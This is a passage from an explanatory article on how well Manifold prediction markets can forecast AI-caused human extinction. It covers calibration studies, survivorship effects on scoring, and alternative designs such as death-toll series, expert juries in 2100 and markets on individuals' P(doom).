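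The EA Forum critic also cited a forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which Manifold did worse than a simple average of predictions from the same number of people. A frequent Manifold user conceded that the site had performed badly, but said the contest took place very early on, before most of its current top traders were active or had enough mana to move prices. The user also recalculated Manifold's calibration over more recent months and found that the earlier bias towards YES had disappeared. Chen and colleagues still found a small bias towards YES in their sample, which runs to 2026.

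*Calibration City*, by wasabipesto, is the largest comparison of matched questions, linking 931 markets across Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi came first overall by only a few percent, and most sites had subjects they were best at. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen wrote that he was "slightly peeved" at how low it ranked. wasabipesto expected the most important AI questions to be long-term, and agreed with a donor that past accuracy might not predict accuracy on those questions.

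Play money doesn't seem to be the main weakness. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which Manifold beat the traditional prediction markets. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because one polling error can affect dozens of races at once. Chen and colleagues cite two older studies, one of which found play money about as accurate as real money for sports, while the other found real money more accurate for other events.

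A student planned a more direct test with at least 150 pairs of matching markets on Manifold and Polymarket. In February 2026, Manifold traders betting on the result gave Polymarket a 44% chance of proving significantly more accurate.

### Low prices and distant deadlines

The extinction markets have low prices and distant deadlines, and ordinary markets with both features tend to overstate the chance of YES. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) describes an early example on Manifold, a market that gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming president in 2024. Betting the 1,000 mana that new users then started with would have lowered the price only to 2%, for a profit of 35 mana after two and a half years, so few people wanted to lock up their mana.

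Researchers measure this kind of error by fitting a curve to many resolved markets. Write odds for the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The curve is then

actual odds = k × (odds implied by the price)^b

With perfect calibration, k and b are both 1. If b is above 1, unlikely events happen less often than their prices suggest. Chen and colleagues found a b of 1.32 for the last prices of ordinary Manifold markets, and their other figures imply a k of about 0.89. On that curve, a market at 14% has a 7–8% chance of resolving YES. The curve fits all prices at once, so this estimate is less reliable than a count of outcomes for markets priced near 14%. The study's closest count combines prices below 20% with those above 80%, where the average overstatement was only 0.8 points.

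The error grows with distance from the deadline, even when traders use real money. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away. For political markets that far from closing, b was 1.73. If k were 1, a price of 14% in those markets would correspond to a chance of about 4%.

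Correcting the 2100 market's price this way would be a mistake. Le puts everything more than a month from closing into one group, and none of Manifold's markets has run for more than five years. Unlike the markets behind these curves, extinction markets also don't pay YES holders who are right, which could push the error in the opposite direction.

Studies of resolved markets also understate the overpricing in long-dated ones. A market on whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve YES as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve NO until 2030. The long-dated markets that have resolved so far therefore include too many YES answers, which makes their prices look less inflated than they were.

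Markets that resolve far in the future may also be slower to correct mistakes. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved prices up or down by five points in hundreds of Manifold markets, and could still detect the effect 60 days later. They excluded markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025, partly because those were less like the markets on other platforms. They thought these longer-term markets might be easier to manipulate.

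### What survivors can check

Even a long record of resolved extinction markets would not show whether their prices were right. If 1,000 planets each had their own Manifold and a market on whether AI would wipe out the inhabitants this year, about 990 planets would survive if the true risk were 1%, and about 800 if it were 20%. In both cases, every survivor would see their own market resolve NO.

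For an ordinary event, such as a volcanic eruption on an uninhabited island, people on all 1,000 planets could compare results. They would count about 10 eruptions if the risk was 1% and about 200 if it was 20%, and could tell which prices had been too low.

The table gives the Brier scores for three possible prices. The second column shows the scores survivors would calculate, and the last two also count the planets where everyone died.

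| Price | Score on surviving planets | Score on all planets, true risk 1% | Score on all planets, true risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.196 |
| 14% | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.160 |

If the true risk of extinction is 20%, a price of 14% is a better forecast than a price of 1%. Survivors would conclude the opposite, because the 1% price scores almost 200 times better when a market resolves NO. More markets would not correct this, because every result survivors could see would also be NO.

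Survival may itself be evidence that the risk was low, though philosophers disagree about whether people can draw this inference from their own survival. If they can, someone who began the year thinking that risks of 1% and 20% were equally likely could raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to about 55%, because survival is more probable under it. The market's resolving NO adds no evidence beyond the fact that they survived.

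At least one extinction market has passed its deadline. It asked whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2026, and its price was 1% in January 2025. The surviving records don't include its last price or its resolution, but NO was the only possible correct resolution, since a YES outcome would have left nobody to record it. A 1% forecast therefore gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, and would get the same score even if the risk had been high and humanity had survived 2025 by luck. The price may also overstate the risk traders saw, because by 2024 Manifold had stopped accepting bets that would push a price below 1%.

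The 2030 market will have the same problem. If humanity is alive on 1 January 2030 and the market resolves NO, the January 2025 price of 4% will score 0.0016. The June 2023 price of 25%, if it was from the same market, will score 0.0625, which looks about 40 times worse. Manifold could then include the market's trades in its hourly sample, where the higher prices would count as further evidence that its users overestimate YES, even if the true probability in June 2023 was 25%.

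## Manifold markets and polls designed so that someone can collect

No one would be left to collect on a YES bet if humanity went extinct, so some Manifold users have instead opened markets on related events that could resolve YES while people are still alive. Most of these markets have attracted very little mana.

### Disasters that kill a stated number of people

scrooge mcduck, who thought the extinction prices uninformative, opened a series of markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least 100 people before 2040, at least 1,000, and so on up to a billion. The AI must be the main cause, and must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Deaths from unrelated disasters don't add up, and an AI that correctly follows an authorised person's orders doesn't count. Each market resolves YES once there is a consensus that the disaster has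 happened, and otherwise NO in January 2040.

The prices below are from Manifold's market *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* in April 2025. The market had nine traders and a volume of Ṁ262, about 26 cents at the 2024 rate.

| Deaths before 2040 | Price, April 2025 | Power law through the top and bottom prices |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% | 55% |
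| At least 10,000 | 36% | 39% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% | 28% |
| At least 1 million | 25% | 20% |
| At least 10 million | 18% | 14% |
| At least 100 million | 16% | 10% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% | 7% |
| Everyone | No market | 5% |

The last column uses an assumption from *The curve of AI death*, scrooge mcduck's post explaining the series. Plagues, wars and financial disasters roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by about the same factor. scrooge mcduck expected AI disasters to follow one too, though perhaps with a "spikier" curve.

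The post gives no figure for extinction, but the prices can supply one. There are seven tenfold steps between 100 deaths and a billion, and the price falls from 78% to 7%, so each step multiplies it by about 0.71. For D deaths, that gives

chance of at least D deaths = 78% × (D/100)^(−0.15)

Extrapolating to the world population of about 8.2 billion gives a 5% chance that AI kills everyone before 2040. The result depends heavily on which prices set the slope. The prices for 100 and a million deaths give 8%, while those for 100 million and a billion give 3%.

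One weakness is that the curve is based on the number of deaths, while extinction depends on whether the survivors die too. A disaster that kills 95% of people is at almost the same point on the curve as one that kills everybody, so the formula gives a 99% chance that the remaining 5% also die. When Jack defended his any-cause price, he used a 40% chance that a collapse of that size would end in extinction.

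### If AI kills everyone or almost no one

The power law also assumes that small disasters are informative about large ones. That conflicts with Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that in most cases where AI kills 5% of humanity, it kills everyone. Another Manifold user asked him what would make the death toll jump from nobody to everybody. scrooge mcduck doubted that the thought experiments behind such views justified moving so far from the usual curve.

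If Yudkowsky is right, extrapolating from prices on smaller death tolls to a chance of extinction is worthless. The prices for 100 and 1,000 deaths alone extrapolate to a 10% chance of extinction. But both prices could be correct if AI never kills more than a few thousand people, so that the true chance of extinction is zero, or if a hostile AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

The markets on larger disasters don't solve this, because their YES holders would have much the same trouble collecting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that it kills a billion people but leaves survivors. The market on a billion deaths should then be at 21%. A trader who cares only about mana would ignore the 20% and value a YES share at about Ṁ0.01. Even that value assumes Manifold still exists after the disaster. A commenter on Manifold thought very few people expected the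 site to exist after AI had killed a billion people, and suggested asking about a dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths instead.

The prices suggest that these traders didn't hold the all-or-nothing view. If they had, the price for a billion deaths would have been close to the price for a million, but it was 18 points lower. Forecasters on Metaculus disagreed widely. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports their median as a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe big enough to kill a tenth of humanity would kill most of it, with the middle half of their answers running from 15% to 87.5%.

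None of these numbers deserves much weight. The same survey's 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths came from an earlier series by scrooge mcduck, with a deadline of 2029. By April 2025, the market with 11 more years to run stood at 36%. They can't both be right unless traders had become much less worried within months, and it is more likely that hardly anyone was comparing them.

Prices for a million deaths before 2040 also differ. In April 2025, scrooge mcduck's market was at 25% and Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* was at 10%. The rogue-AI market had three traders and Ṁ200 of volume. It excludes risks that the operators knew about and ignored, which could justify a lower price. But Manifold's market on the date of the first million deaths has the same exclusion, and its answers up to 2040 totaled 15% in June 2025.

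Traders also can't be sure what counts. Jonathan Ray asked whether a pandemic would qualify if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. scrooge mcduck hadn't decided, and said it would depend on the laboratory's safety record, how much people blamed its staff, and how much the AI had contributed. Yudkowsky had asked almost the same question, because he thought an AI-assisted pandemic was the most likely way for half a billion people to die while Manifold kept working. That makes the undecided case one of the most important for the upper half of the series.

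One commenter wanted these markets to replace the "tired" ones on extinction. They work better for smaller disasters, which people would survive and could agree about. Smaller disasters also attract more traders. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which would also resolve YES if 100 people died, has had 70 traders and Ṁ3,945 of volume. We can't infer much about extinction from these markets unless the power law holds all the way up to it.

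### Cancelling the market before the answer is known

Yudkowsky's own 2030 question is still about extinction, but it resolves N/A when 2027 arrives, so no observation of the world ever corrects its price. A YES buyer can sell at a profit before then but has to return the profit at the N/A resolution, which makes it in effect an interest-free loan until January 2027. The loan gives some reward to a pessimist, who may expect to die before repaying it.

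Another user copied the design for a question on whether humanity will go extinct if someone builds superintelligence by 2030. It stood at 32% in the survey, well above the markets without that condition, as one would expect if superintelligence is the main danger.

### A jury in 2100

Isaac King's market will resolve according to a poll of experts in 2100 on what the right estimate was in 2023. He plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), AI professionals and, if there are any, superintelligences. Presumably a YES share pays whatever percentage the experts choose, so an answer of 20% would pay Ṁ0.20. In September 2025 the price was 38%, with 17 traders and Ṁ388 of volume.

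The experts who answer the poll will all be survivors. The Manifold user Camille Perrin objected that hindsight bias "will be enormous", arguing that if advanced AI always leads to doom, a poll can happen only where nobody built it, and only biased humans will answer. Another user replied that few people think a non-genocidal AI is impossible, and that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without enormous hindsight bias.

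The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because survival would bias the jury's answers even if every juror were honest and well informed. Suppose that, on the evidence available in 2023, AI was equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 90% risk of killing everyone, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk. The right estimate of the risk would then have been 46%. A jury would meet in only 10% of the dangerous worlds but in 98% of the safe ones, so about 91% of juries would be in safe worlds. If each jury named the risk its own world had faced, the answers would average about 10%.

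King asked for the estimate that was right in 2023, so a careful jury would try to ignore what happened afterwards and answer 46%. The market therefore measures both how large the risk was and how well future experts will set hindsight aside. Its long deadline also makes profit a poor reason to trade, even though both sides could collect.

A similar market resolves sooner, but its criterion is vaguer. It is on whether experts in 2050 will generally agree that the concern over AI risk in the 2020s was justified, and it stood at 75% on Manifold on 17 January 2025. Experts could easily agree that a 5% risk justified concern, so that probability is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk of extinction.

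### What people will say about their own estimates

Other markets resolve according to someone's stated P(doom), the probability they give to AI ending in catastrophe. Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals* covers ten people and defines the catastrophe as misaligned superintelligence wiping out humanity. It resolves once a sufficiently strict Manifold market with at least 50 traders, on whether superintelligence will arrive by a date less than a year away, has stayed above 50% for most of a month.

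| Person | July 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 95% |
| Scott Alexander, author of Astral Codex Ten | 63% | 63% |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 57% | 44% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 55% | 55% |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | 50% | 35% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 41% | 32% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 41% | 41% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 41% | 50% |
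| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 24% | 15% |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | 20% | 10% |

These prices are forecasts of what each person will say just before superintelligence, which could differ a lot from what they say now. Four of the ten prices on Manifold hadn't changed by October, so probably few people were betting on those answers.

The design gives YES holders a chance to spend their winnings before the danger arrives, but it needs a clear number from each person, and people rarely give one in the required form. The creator plans to convert phrases into percentages, with "a tossup" becoming 50%, and may cancel the answer for anyone who refuses to give an opinion. For example, Axios reported Evan Hubinger's estimate as over 10% within a decade, but this market doesn't have that deadline, and "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

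Kendiukhov has one market on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year, and another on whether he will claim to be more than 90% sure. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a market on whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong. It resolves N/A if everybody dies within two years of the automation. All three markets depend on Yudkowsky's public statements, whether or not he is right about AI.

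The weakest of these designs lets someone bet on their own opinion. Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* stood at 95% in late 2024 or early 2025, with seven traders and a volume of Ṁ920. Its creator, Joern, promised to resolve it to their own estimate at the start of 2025, and had bet YES, according to Manifold's label beside their comments. Joern didn't count human extinction as doom if the AI then filled the universe with happy beings. Another user objected that this was still doom for everyone who had died.

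Markets on surveys of researchers are harder to rig. In Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, 59 people had traded Ṁ2,500, and the price was 19% some time after 24 January 2026. By then the creator had published a survey of 21 people at ICLR, a machine learning conference, with a mean of 18.7%, and planned to use it to resolve the market unless other surveys turned up. The price mostly reflected that result. The survey's median was 10%, so the creator's choice of the mean nearly doubled the answer.

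The other well-traded example, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), resolves on whether the median answer in a large survey of AI experts is above 5%. In May 2026 it was at 69%, with 49 traders and Ṁ3,300 of volume. The 69% was the chance of a median above 5%, not the chance of extinction. The median had been exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023, so a change of half a point could decide the market. One automated trader bet NO partly because people tend to answer with round numbers.

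Traders may see little to gain even from a market on researchers' opinions. A commenter on Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI*, which had 14 traders, explained that if the answer will be between 5% and 35%, the most anyone can win is small compared with the mana they must commit.

### One vote each

Manifold also has polls, in which each user gets one vote and stakes nothing. The most direct test of whether the market price is a mana-weighted poll would be to compare it with a poll on extinction taken around the same date, but no such pair seems to exist. The closest substitute is a forecast of a poll on a much broader worry. On 17 January 2025, when Randall's market was at 4%, traders expected 66% of Manifold users to say, a year later, that an AI intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) was a significant concern before 2075.

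The Manifold user plasmabloggin has run the right kind of survey on other subjects. About 150 Manifold users answered philosophy questions, and *Survey Results Pt. 4* compares their answers with markets on how the votes would go. Traders gave an 81% chance that most respondents would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor, and 129 chose one box while 13 chose both. Traders wrongly expected most respondents not to believe in free will; believers outnumbered non-believers 50 to 43. Because these markets paid out on the votes, they show that traders can often guess their fellow users' opinions, but they don't show that prices match those opinions when nobody can collect a payout.

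For extinction, someone would have to ask the 2030 market's traders for their probabilities and record the market price that day. If the market works as a mana-weighted poll, the price should be closer to the average of their answers weighted by stake than to the unweighted average. A price well below both averages would suggest that the lack of a YES payout was lowering it.
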